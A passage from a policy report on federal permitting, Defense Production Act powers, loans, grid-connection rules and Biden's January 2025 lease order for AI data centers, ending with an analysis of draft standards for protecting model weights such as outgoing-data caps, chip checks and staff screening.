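A developer can also lose a permit after an agency grants it. Domenech wanted Congress to limit who can sue over permits and how long the cases take. The legal website Lawfare describes another risk, that a project needs dozens of approvals and has to keep them all until it is finished. The Obama administration approved the Dakota Access oil pipeline but, after protests grew, withheld an easement the pipeline needed. The Trump administration ordered work to stop on offshore wind farms that already had permits. In principle, an agency could use the same power against a data center whose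 developer broke its security promises. But a developer who has seen these reversals will discount a promise of faster approval.

### Priority orders for turbines and transformers

Permits don't shorten the wait for power equipment, so IFP proposed using Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require suppliers to fill certain orders before other commercial work. The government would label a developer's contract for turbines, transformers or switchgear a "rated order", and the manufacturer would have to fill it first. The same authority covers components and raw materials, such as the special steel in transformer cores.

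IFP expected this to shorten projects significantly but gave no figure. Halving the 128-week average wait for a large transformer would save the buyer about fifteen months.

However, a rated order moves a buyer up the line without increasing the year's production of transformers, so other buyers would wait longer. Those buyers might be utilities that need the same equipment to replace old transformers or connect new power plants. And if the government gave a rating to every data center above 100 MW, the data centers would again be waiting behind each other. Ratings work only if officials give them to a few projects, so officials need some basis for choosing. Security could be one, as long as the company has to meet the security requirements before the equipment is delivered.

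Other federal policy may lengthen the same queue. On August 26, 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the Energy Department block purchases of foreign grid equipment it considers a security risk, including some batteries, inverters and control systems. The National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* predicts that uncertainty about the rules will disrupt purchasing, finance and permits well before the department enforces them. The department is supposed to set up a process for approving safe suppliers in advance, which would help.

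### Paying for more factories

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government address the shortage of power equipment by offering loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments to companies that expand production the country needs for its defense. A transformer maker with a guaranteed buyer can build a new factory with less risk of unsold stock.

On April 20, 2026, President Trump invoked Title III of the Defense Production Act for energy. According to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*, he signed five determinations, covering coal and baseload power, large energy infrastructure, grid equipment, petroleum, and natural gas. In each, he found that industry could not meet defense needs in time without federal help. He also waived the act's usual preliminary steps, including notice to Congress and waiting periods,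 so that the Energy Department could start making deals right away.

According to the construction magazine ENR, the determinations identified no projects, funding or award dates, whereas the Biden administration's use of the act for heat pumps had come with $250 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* noted that the administration and Congress would still have to find the money. Another $375 million was available for supporting work such as analysis and talks with affected companies and communities. Analysts interviewed for S&P Global's *Impact of Trump's Defense Production Act move to boost energy supplies uncertain* (2026) expected the effects to vary by sector and saw a risk of lawsuits.

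In *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, Boudreau (2026) reported in October that the Energy Department was drawing on Defense Production Act funds for the grid as a Biden-era grant program ran out. More capacity on existing lines could help data centers fairly soon. New factories will take longer, so they will probably do little for developers choosing sites today.

This tool is also awkward for a bargain over AI security, because the government would sign its contract with a transformer maker, which has no model weights to protect. To set security terms, the government would need a second agreement with whoever bought the transformers.

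### Can the Defense Production Act override environmental law?

Some advocates believe the act can remove legal obstacles as well as pay for equipment. Title III allows the government to act "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP argued that this probably lets the government bypass procedural requirements such as NEPA, at least for projects the act finances, and perhaps state environmental rules and local zoning too. If IFP is right, a loan under the act could spare a project years of reviews, and perhaps also local zoning decisions that the federal government otherwise can't overrule.

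People on different political sides have made this argument. In 2022 the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, used the same words to argue that a president could build clean energy faster without the cooperation of Congress or the states.

The waivers of April 2026 lift only the act's own preliminary steps, so they don't settle the question. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* points out that support under the act does not automatically displace other laws. IFP conceded that projects under the act had gone through NEPA so far, and that federal regulations required them to. Writing about President Trump's January 2025 declaration of an energy emergency, FAI (the Foundation for American Innovation) observed that nobody had ever tested the clause against environmental law and that courts do not always treat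 such wording as unlimited.

On March 3, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an order under the Defense Production Act overrides contrary state law, including state permit requirements, according to the National Law Review's *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act* (2026). Ten days later, the Energy Department used the act to order Sable Offshore, an oil company, to restart a California pipeline that state regulators had kept closed after a 2015 spill (Dodge and Tucker, *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, 2026).

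The Sable case concerns state law and an existing pipeline, so it doesn't show that the government can skip federal review of an unbuilt power plant. The opinion also comes from the government's own lawyers, so a judge is free to disagree with it.

IFP also argued that courts may be lenient about NEPA violations when national security is at stake, citing the Supreme Court case *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*. It added that NEPA's rules allow shortened reviews in emergencies, which the Defense Department used during the Gulf War in 1990. The administration has since relied on its energy emergency to speed up reviews of extractive projects. Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) finds that this departs from past practice and "rests on shaky legal ground".

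These shortcuts are worth little to a cautious developer until a court upholds one for a new power plant. A normal review takes longer, but if a company skips it, a judge could stop the work halfway, after the company has spent billions. Banks will consider that risk before they lend.

### Federal loans

Federal loans help most with power plants that private lenders consider too risky. Banks want to see that similar plants have run at predictable cost, and a new kind of reactor has no such record. According to IFP, NuScale, the first company to get US approval for a small reactor design, lost a deal with a group of utilities in Utah. After material costs and interest rates rose, NuScale asked the utilities to pay 50% more for power and to commit to 80% of the output, up from 26%, and they declined.

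Geothermal plants have a similar problem, because somebody has to pay for the first large plant that proves the technology. Fervo, one of the leading companies, had run a pilot that produced 3.5 MW. IFP estimates that a 5 GW cluster would need about 1,500 wells, though the oil and gas industry routinely drills more than that.

Even a gas plant can be hard to finance if it depends on one data center. Gas turbines take close to 20 years to pay off, but a data center's chips last around four, and the owner might install the next set somewhere else. EO 14318 directs the Commerce Department to organize loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements for qualifying projects. An offtake agreement, which is a promise to buy a plant's output, would protect investors if the data center moved.

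Federal money can also slow a project down, because it may trigger a NEPA review. In IFP's example, the developer of a small reactor with an Energy Department loan might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, siting and nuclear approvals before the review is finished and the department can pay out anything. IFP's proposed exclusions for early work would let the department pay the loan in stages as the project met its milestones. The Agriculture and Interior Departments already have similar exclusions for routine financial transactions.

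Under EO 14318's simpler approach, federal finance does not count as a major federal action if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it. The order presumes the agency lacks that control when the government supplies less than half of a project's total cost. The government could therefore lend just under $1 billion to a $2 billion power plant without a NEPA review of the loan. The plant might still need a review for another reason, such as being on federal land.

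This rule is in tension with a security bargain, because the exemption depends on the agency having limited involvement in the project, and strict security terms would involve it closely. Suppose the Energy Department lent 40% of the cost of a campus and insisted on approving its layout, inspecting its servers and screening its staff. An opponent could argue that the department had substantial control and that the loan therefore needed a full review. A judge might agree, because the 50% figure is only a presumption. A lender could reduce this risk by specifying the level of protection and leaving the design to the borrower.

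The time loans would save is hard to estimate, and IFP gave no figure in months. Loans may save no time for a company that can pay for its own gas plant.

### Connecting large loads to the grid

States control most retail sales of electricity and most decisions about where power plants, lines and data centers can go. Federal authority over the grid mainly covers interstate transmission, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates.

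In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to use that authority for data centers. His proposal, which covered loads above 20 MW, would have standardized the studies utilities carry out before connecting a large customer and let a data center and its power plant apply together. It would also have required the customer to pay in full for any grid upgrades. FERC had traditionally not regulated how customers connect to the grid, but many in the industry expected it to respond with a single national rule.

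In December FERC had already found fault with the rules that PJM, the country's largest grid operator, applied to data centers sharing a site with a power plant. POWER Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) reports that FERC told PJM to create three new kinds of service for those that could limit how much power they drew from the grid. In June 2026 FERC extended these services more generally to customers with their own generation, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). A developer with gas turbines on site can therefore ask for a smaller connection, which should put less strain on the grid.

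FERC took its biggest step on June 18, 2026, when it ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their rules for large customers or propose better ones within 60 days. It wanted quicker studies, protection for other customers from rising costs, and new services for data centers that can cut their consumption when the grid is short of power. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a "large load" as 50 MW or more at a single site.

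These orders did less than their publicity suggested. They changed no rules by themselves and did not apply outside the six regions, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Most of Texas, including Abilene, is outside those regions. FERC also avoided claiming the broad authority that Wright's proposal had implied. According to Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, FERC kept his proposal open in case the regional approach fails, and Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators didn't find their own.

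The limits became clearer in October, when FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large customers first in a shortage if they had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC did so because the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

Grid operators filed their answers to the June orders on November 16. PJM wants to study new customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own generation, and clearer costs. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five operators proposing sweeping reforms.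 As of late November 2026, FERC still has to rule on the proposals.

A one-year study would help, but the developer would still have to wait for the new substation or line that the study shows is needed. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, has an approved service that avoids some of this wait. For up to seven years, a large customer can be connected on the condition that the operator may interrupt its supply. With batteries or turbines on site, a data center could start work long before the grid was ready to serve it fully.

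Grid operators already impose financial and electrical conditions, and FERC wants more of them. Under the June orders, according to the law firm White & Case, large customers would guarantee a minimum payment toward the grid and provide strict financial security for it. A faster connection for companies that protect their model weights would be much harder to defend, because federal law forbids undue discrimination between customers. FERC objected to PJM's plan even though the plan distinguished between customers by something that plainly affects the grid, which the strength of a company's computer security mostly doesn't. Congress could change the law, or a state could set a security condition where it controls the connection.

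| Tool | Delay it removes | Evidence of time saved | Can a security condition go with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease of federal land with existing transmission | Search for a site, and the wait for a new line | New lines take ten years on average, but the lease triggers a NEPA review that private land can avoid | Yes, in the lease, for as long as it lasts |
| Categorical exclusion | Detailed NEPA review | Weeks instead of months or years, according to IFP | Not easily, since it depends on environmental effects, but the lease or loan behind it can carry one |
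| FAST-41 | Reviews that follow one another | 25% per project, by the Permitting Council director's estimate | Only loosely, through the choice of which projects to list first |
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | Queue for turbines and transformers | IFP expects a significant saving but gives no figure, and other buyers wait longer | Yes, before delivery |
| Defense Production Act finance for manufacturers | Shortage of equipment | The April 2026 determinations gave no timelines | Only through a second agreement with the data center |
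| Federal loan | Wait for private investors | IFP gives no estimate in months | Yes, until the borrower repays it, though close control may trigger NEPA |
| Federal rules on grid connection | Slow or repeated studies | PJM proposes a one-year study, which FERC has not approved | Yes for payments and electricity use, but probably not for model security without a new law |

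## The January 2025 executive order that put the exchange into leases

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Companies would lease federal land and get faster permits and help with the grid. In return, they would cover all the costs, bring new clean power, protect their models and let the government evaluate them. Because the security terms would be in the leases, they could bind a developer for as long as it occupied the land.

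The order had five aims: national security, economic competitiveness, clean power, low electricity prices and good conditions for workers. The leases therefore had to serve other goals besides security.

### From site to lease

The Defense and Energy Departments each had until February 28, 2025, to identify, "if possible," at least three sites that could hold a frontier AI data center and the clean power plants to serve it. They were to prefer sites near high-voltage lines with unused capacity. The Interior Department had until March 15 to look for land where companies could build more clean power plants for these data centers.

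By March 31 the two departments would open a competition, which would close within 30 days. Applicants would describe their finances, their construction schedule and the AI training they planned to do. They would also propose security measures, including rules on who and what could enter the site. The departments would announce winners by June 30.

The order listed security as one of sixteen unweighted criteria for choosing the winners. The others included financing, labor standards, water use and the quality of the applicant's engineers, so a company with plenty of money and mediocre security could have won. Winners gained only the chance to apply for a lease and permits. A company that got both would own its buildings on federal land.

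The remaining deadlines were tight. Agencies aimed to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025, builders were to start by January 1, 2026, and the sites were to run at full capacity by December 31, 2027. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* described these as gigawatt-scale data centers, so the schedule allowed two years to build a site about the size of Abilene. At Abilene, which had a substation from the start and later added gas turbines, six of eight buildings were ready after about 27 months. A winner that ordered a large transformer on June 30, 2025, at the then-average wait of 128 weeks, would have received it in mid-December 2027, less than three weeks before the full-capacity deadline.

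### The ten lease terms

Section 4(h) of the order lists ten requirements for the leases. Some are duties an inspector could check, while others depend on documents that nobody had written yet.

| Term | What the order settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Target dates for starting construction and reaching full capacity | What happens if the developer misses them |
| Clean power | Enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour | How to verify the match |
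| Costs | The developer pays for construction, environmental reviews, power lines, eventual removal and the market value of the land | Very little |
| Security | Compliance with standards that protect the site and the model weights | Which standards |
| Evaluation | A signed memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | What access the institute gets, and when |
| Investors | Reports on who provides money, and limits on anyone the departments object to | How much detail, and who is unacceptable |
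| Government use | Access to models for national security work, on terms at least as good as market rates | Which models and uses |
| Small firms | A plan to offer them spare computing power | How much |
| Further clean energy | A duty to explore sources such as geothermal | Whether to build any |
| American chips | An "appropriate share" of advanced chips made in the United States, or a plan to make such chips usable | The size of the share |

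The terms on costs and clean power were the most exact. Clean power had to match a data center's electricity use hour by hour. Many companies match theirs over a whole year, which lets surplus solar power at noon offset gas power at night. With hourly matching, a 1 GW data center with solar panels would need 12 gigawatt-hours from batteries or another clean source to get through a twelve-hour night. The clean power also had to come from new plants able to deliver it to the site.

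The security term covered model weights that a company developed, used or stored at the site or in the course of work there. On a natural reading, this would have included a copy that a researcher took elsewhere. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST and the AI Safety Institute, still had to choose the security standards from existing ones, and the institute would then write new guidelines for frontier AI. The order didn't specify which attackers a site should be able to stop, so the standards could have required protection against ordinary criminals or against foreign intelligence services.

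The order gave the Defense Department a year to issue more detailed regulations. These would protect the computing hardware at the department's sites, include penalties, and apply the "high-impact" standards of FedRAMP, the program through which the government approves cloud services for its own use. The Energy Department would impose much the same rules on its land where the law allowed.

The regulations were due on January 14, 2026, two weeks after construction was supposed to begin. A developer might have had to redesign a building already under construction, because strong protection can change a data center's design. The Defense Department would also review the rules every year, so a tenant couldn't know when it signed the lease what security would eventually cost.

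The evaluation term had a similar gap. It covered every model that a company trained, ran or stored at the site, including models trained elsewhere. But the memorandum only had to "facilitate" joint research and evaluations to assess national security and other significant risks. Nothing required a company to submit a model before releasing it, or to change or withhold one that did badly in an evaluation.

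The government would have had firmer control over investors. On national security grounds, the Defense and Energy Secretaries could require a company to limit any person's money or involvement in the data center and the models running there. This could have affected several large projects. IFP noted, for example, that Microsoft had formed an investment partnership with BlackRock and MGX, a firm based in the United Arab Emirates.

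The order gave officials access to a company's models roughly as customers. The company had to offer its models for national security work, but it could charge for them. It also had to take part in regular assessments of what the models meant for national security.

### Which company would have to comply

Developers, operators and AI companies are often separate businesses, and the order only partly accounted for this. It let one company own a site and another operate it. Most of its terms applied to "non-Federal parties," which it defined as private companies that enter into a contract with one of the two departments. An AI company that rented computing power from a leaseholder might never sign such a contract, so those terms might not apply to it.

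Suppose a federal site had the same arrangement as Abilene, with Crusoe building, Oracle running the servers and OpenAI using them. Crusoe and Oracle could sign the memorandum on evaluations, but neither could give the AI Safety Institute access to OpenAI's models. The departments could have solved this by making OpenAI sign too, or by forbidding Oracle to accept a customer that hadn't agreed to evaluations, but the order didn't require them to do either.

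The chip term was even narrower because it applied to "AI developers owning and operating" the data centers. Read literally, it would have covered a company that trained models in its own buildings, but no one in the Abilene arrangement.

The Biden White House listed high labor standards and prevailing wages among the obligations in the leases, but the order counts labor standards toward choosing a winner and doesn't include them in the ten lease terms. The instruction to write security regulations also cites the wrong subsection, the one with the criteria for choosing winners, presumably instead of the one with the lease terms. The clause on costs makes the same mistake when it refers to clean power. A careful lease could have fixed these problems, but the departments would have had less than six months to write one.

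### "To the extent consistent"

Under this phrase, the departments had to include a term only if they had the legal power to do so and if it was compatible with defense, national security or the public interest.

The first is routine. Executive orders normally tell agencies to stay within the law, because a president can't give a department powers that Congress hasn't granted. If the Energy Department's leasing powers didn't let it restrict a tenant's investors, it would have had to leave that restriction out of the lease.

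The public-interest wording gave the secretaries discretion over the lease conditions. A secretary who thought hourly matching would leave the sites empty could have dropped it as contrary to the public interest. The same reasoning could have removed the security standards or the evaluations. A new administration could therefore have kept the order in force and still offered leases without its main conditions.

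The order calls for American chips "to the maximum extent practicable." If a department had copied that phrase into a lease, a tenant that bought none could have argued that buying any was impractical. A lease that required 20% of the chips by value to be American would have left much less room for dispute. The order allowed the departments to set a specific share and directed them to decide on it with Commerce.

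Like most executive orders, this one created no rights that anyone could enforce in court, so nobody could have used it to sue a department for leaving the security terms out of a lease. The government could have enforced a signed lease as a contract, but section 4(h) set no penalty for breaking the terms and didn't mention ending a lease early. Only the later security regulations had to include penalties.

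### IFP's criticisms

IFP wanted an exchange of this kind but thought the order had important shortcomings: it had no full plan for permits or scarce equipment, it required clean power, and its security requirements were too weak.

The criticism of the permitting plan is partly fair, but the order did try to shorten the NEPA review that comes with a federal lease. Each department would assign staff to these projects. The Defense Department would study the common environmental effects of AI data centers once, so each site's review could build on that work. Agencies had 60 days to look for useful categorical exclusions, and consultations on endangered species would take 90 days where possible.

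These were sensible measures, but most of their deadlines were goals that agencies could miss. The general study was due when the competition closed, by the end of April at the latest, which left about fifteen weeks to write it. The order offered no faster route through the many state and local permits that new power lines would probably need, as the law firm Gibson Dunn pointed out in *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025). It also didn't address local distribution grids, which states generally regulate.

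The order included some tools for equipment shortages, although IFP claimed it had none. The Energy Department was to publish yearly forecasts of transformer supply and demand. It could also buy transformers and resell them later, which would give manufacturers a reason to expand. IFP was right about gas turbines, since the order did nothing to increase their supply.

That omission followed from the clean-power rule. Ordinary gas turbines, like those Crusoe installed at Abilene, didn't qualify. The order counted a gas plant as clean only if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide and stored it permanently, and IFP expected carbon capture, like nuclear power, to face shortages of workers and equipment.

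To get clean power quickly, the order directed officials to look for planned clean power plants that already had permission to connect to the grid but had no buyer and hadn't started construction. It also called for new clean plants at old fossil-fuel sites, where they could use the existing grid connection. Both methods avoid part of the wait for a connection.

These methods might have supplied some sites, but probably not with steady gigawatt-scale power by 2027. New reactors could take much longer. The order called for a list of up to ten places where they could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035, eight years after the first sites were due to open.

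Gas wouldn't always have met the schedule either. IFP wrote that an efficient gas plant takes at least three years to build, so one begun in mid-2025 would have opened in mid-2028, though smaller turbines like Crusoe's were faster. IFP also noted that most of the big AI builders had promised to decarbonize by 2030. They might have accepted a duty to replace gas with clean power by then, but the order required clean power from the day a site began operating.

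This is the strongest of IFP's criticisms because the clean-power rule worked against the earlier start that the order offered companies. A company might accept extra costs to open sooner, but it has no reason to accept a condition that delays the opening by as much as faster permits bring it forward. Officials who cared about emissions as much as speed could still defend the rule, because every gigawatt of ordinary gas power would have undercut one of the order's five aims, and the gas plants might have run for decades. But if the main purpose was to protect AI models, a deadline for switching to clean power would have given companies more reason to accept the security terms.

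IFP's complaint about security is harder to judge, because the order left most of the standards to be set later. IFP wanted companies to follow seven existing standards, including the FedRAMP level that the order required for hardware. The order differed more clearly from IFP's proposal in what the government would contribute. IFP wanted intelligence agencies to help secure the sites directly, including by tracking shipments of equipment. Under the order, the government would provide guidelines and evaluations but little practical help of this kind, so companies would have had to find most of the expertise themselves.

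### Six months in force

President Trump at first liked the idea of using federal land. Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR on January 24 that Trump wanted to keep this part of Biden's policy, even as he overturned dozens of others.

The Energy Department went furthest in carrying out the order. On April 3, 2025, it named 16 sites, far more than the three Biden had asked for, in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*. The trade publication Bisnow, in *DOE Announces Plan For Data Centers On Federal Land*, described this as moving a Biden-era initiative forward. The department kept Biden's targets of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027.

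The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) asked companies and communities for their views. It stated that it was not a solicitation, so it did not start the competition that was due by March 31. It cited Trump's January 23 AI order as its policy basis and said that leases might require developers to bear all the costs. It did not mention standards for model weights or evaluations by the AI Safety Institute, and it raised cybersecurity only in a question about challenges that companies might face at the sites.

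The Defense Department appears to have published no list of sites while the order was in force. The Air Force had been studying possible locations since early 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The magazine attributed the study to a January order by Trump, but the instruction it quoted comes from his July order. Biden's January order had told the department to look for sites, so it may have prompted the study. The Air Force offered land to developers only in October, when Biden's order was no longer in force.

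On July 23, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order in a single sentence of EO 14318. The deadline for choosing winners had passed three weeks earlier without a competition, and the security regulations were not due for almost another six months. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that the old order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements."

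The order did contain climate requirements. It had no separate section on diversity, and the closest provisions were probably its labor standards, some of which came from an earlier Biden order, and its support for small firms. In its explanation, the administration did not object to protecting model weights or evaluating models. Those requirements ended with the rest of the order, and EO 14318 did not replace them.

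The revocation is therefore weak evidence that security conditions are politically impossible, because the order combined them with clean power and labor standards, which the new administration had other reasons to reject. A narrower order might have lasted longer, though the Energy Department left the security terms out of its April request while Biden's order was still in force.

The order also provides no evidence of whether companies would have accepted the exchange, because none ever received a lease to sign. The Energy Department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* later reported "enormous interest" in the department's April request, but the companies that responded to it were being offered land without the security terms.

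The order's short life shows how easily a president can keep the offer and drop the conditions. The departments could lease land under older laws that don't require a tenant to protect its models, so Trump didn't need Congress to continue the offer on easier terms. Signed leases would have been harder to undo, because revoking an executive order doesn't by itself cancel a contract. Biden's schedule left the first leases to his successor, and the detailed security rules would have come even later. A president who wanted such terms in contracts would need to start early in a term and have the security standards ready before the competition opens.

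## What the government could ask: protection of model weights

A lease would have to name a standard for protecting model weights, because an inspector could not check compliance with a general instruction to protect them. The January 2025 order left the choice of standard to NIST, but nobody had written one for AI data centers at the time. Several groups have since started, and their drafts show what a contract could require and how early a developer would need to know the requirements.

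### Standards for other kinds of information

Of the seven existing standards on IFP's list, four matter most here:

- NIST SP 800-171 sets rules for protecting controlled unclassified information, meaning government information that is sensitive but not secret.
- The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether contractors protect such information. Level 3 covers the most sensitive of it and assumes attackers such as state-sponsored hackers.
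- FedRAMP High applies to cloud services that hold highly sensitive unclassified data. Its requirements come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls.
- FIPS 140-3 covers the equipment that encrypts data and stores the keys.

The others concern access rights and safe software development. A contract could already cite any of these, and CMMC and FedRAMP have assessors in place. But they protect particular kinds of information, which don't include a private company's model weights. A company could hold a CMMC certificate for the servers that handle its defense work while keeping its weights on other servers that no assessor had checked. The contract would therefore have to state that the weights count as protected information.

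Because even the full list would not stop the strongest attackers, IFP wanted NIST to look for gaps, particularly in the hardware standards.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used older standards, including SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models and faces threats from capable states and sophisticated insiders. It finds that the standards work well in the settings they were written for but fall short for AI training, which was not one of those settings.

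Companies usually inspect data as it enters or leaves a data center. But in a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips, in volumes that may be too large to inspect, and the chips' own network has no point where a security tool could monitor it. During a long training run, the software also regularly saves portable copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that work can resume after a failure. The usual standards include too little guidance on who may open them.

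The foundation recommends a control overlay, which is a list of changes and additions that adapts an existing catalogue of controls to one kind of facility. The overlay would start from the strictest set of controls in SP 800-53 and add what AI clusters need. The foundation's analysis assumes that a single company owns and uses the site, so it doesn't settle how to divide the duties at a campus like Abilene, where three companies share control.

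### The drafts of 2026

In July 2026 NIST published a draft of its own, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026). It compares AI data centers with the supercomputers that scientists use, for which NIST already has an overlay. Guo works in NIST's Computer Security Division and Tomlinson at CAISI. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that those two offices write a standard together, with help from the Defense and Homeland Security Departments.

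The NIST draft covers only the computing environment, meaning the systems that run AI workloads, store their data and control access to them. It leaves the fence, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. The threats it describes range from careless employees to state-sponsored hackers, but it doesn't specify which ones a site should be able to stop.

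The draft's recommendations are sensible but general. It recommends that operators log user queries and model responses, verify every user and device continuously, and require a person to approve critical actions. It also recommends chips that keep data encrypted and isolated even from the operators themselves. An inspector would have trouble failing an operator under the draft, because Guo and Tomlinson offer "possible solutions" and set no minimum. They present the draft as groundwork for later guidelines and acknowledge that AI data centers still lack established standards. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as carrying out the AI Action Plan's call for new technical standards. NIST took comments until September 25.

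Two other efforts are less far along. NIST and the Defense Department's supercomputing program organized a July workshop on AI data center security. The agenda (NIST, 2026) listed talks by Tomlinson on CAISI's "AI data center security standard framework" and by Jair Aguirre of RAND on an "SL3 standard". CAISI's framework is presumably part of the effort to cover the entire site, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as ongoing. RAND's standard would address criminal syndicates and insiders if it follows RAND's definition of SL3. Neither appears to have a public text that a contract could cite. A public SL3 standard would be useful because SL3 is probably the highest level that a government could soon demand of many sites.

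The most detailed draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims for much higher security. Version 0.1, published for the SL5 Task Force in March, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who can spend several years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so this version covers only the measures that take years to prepare. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, and the complete standard would also build on the Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information.

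The design puts the company's research and development systems on a network with no internet connection. Inside that network are "weight enclaves", small networks for the computers that work directly with the weights. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there.

Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA) contributed to the draft, though the task force notes that they don't necessarily endorse all of it. One weakness of the draft as a contract is that the company decides which of its models are capable enough to need protection, and its own security chief approves the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private approval provides meaningful assurance. A government that gave land or power in return would want to set the capability threshold itself and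 send its own inspector.

### A cap on outgoing data

Under the SL5 draft, hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second. The limit hinders theft of a model's weights even if nobody notices the attempt, because the weights are much larger than the model's normal output.

Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. A 10-gigabit line could carry them out in about 13 minutes. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second on outgoing data would stretch the theft to 116 days. The same cap would let through about 25,000 four-byte tokens of text per second, or roughly two billion a day. That may be plenty for a company's own researchers, but a popular chatbot would need more. A thief could halve the time by storing each number less precisely, so the company has to set the cap for the smallest copy worth stealing.

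Those figures are illustrative. Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit open because it depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants to delay a thief. Once a contract sets a limit, an inspector can test it by trying to send data out faster. Guo and Tomlinson also mention rate limits as an option for high-security sites.

The cap makes it hard for companies to train one model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft does this by linking distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables. The sites have to exchange updates, which can be as large as the model itself, and at 100 kilobytes per second a one-terabyte update would take the same 116 days. The SL5 draft confines each enclave to one facility and allows larger transfers only on encrypted drives that people carry between sites. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make distributed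 training infeasible and have asked for other ideas.

Under IFP's proposal, a 5 GW cluster would probably span several data centers, so strict SL5 terms could rule out the kind of project that a Special Compute Zone is supposed to attract. A lease would also have to define "facility", since Abilene alone has eight buildings.

A cap also doesn't prevent distillation, in which an attacker asks a model many questions and trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers, because the cap is designed to let answers through. The company can make imitation harder by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, which also saves bandwidth, but it still has to send customers the answers.

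### Checks on chips and other hardware

A chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so the SL5 draft requires the chip to block the server around it from accessing its memory, encrypt its links to other chips, run only signed code and resist tampering. The chip also needs a secret key, installed at the factory, to prove its identity and what software it is running.

Current chips don't do all of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. A chipmaker has to add the missing features before it sends the design to the factory, years before a data center can buy the chip. The developer of a single site has little influence over this because, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, buyers have limited bargaining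 power with so few suppliers.

Supply checks are easier to write into a contract. Before accepting a shipment, the buyer tests a sample of the chips to see whether the server can read their protected memory and whether the chips reject unsigned versions of their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. Technicians can look for altered parts with X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. An inspector can read the records and repeat some of the tests.

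These checks are better at catching counterfeits and parts altered in transit than flaws an attacker put into the chip at the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a flaw could bypass every other protection, so they want chipmakers to guard design and manufacturing as well. IAPS is also concerned about the rest of the data center, which still depends on some components from China. It wants governments to identify those components and move production to more trusted places, which no developer could do within one construction schedule.

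### Staff screening

The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five levels by how close they bring a person to the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for government security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. Some staff must report foreign contacts or notify the company when they travel, and those at the top accept restrictions on later jobs.

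Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Important operations on the weights also need two people's approval. These two-person rules make it harder for a single dishonest employee to steal a model, and they partly compensate for the limits of private screening. An inspector can compare the entry logs with the list of cleared staff.

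At a site like Abilene, the list would have to include Crusoe's building engineers, Oracle's technicians and OpenAI's researchers, so a promise from one company would not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how even a single company would screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

### Shielding

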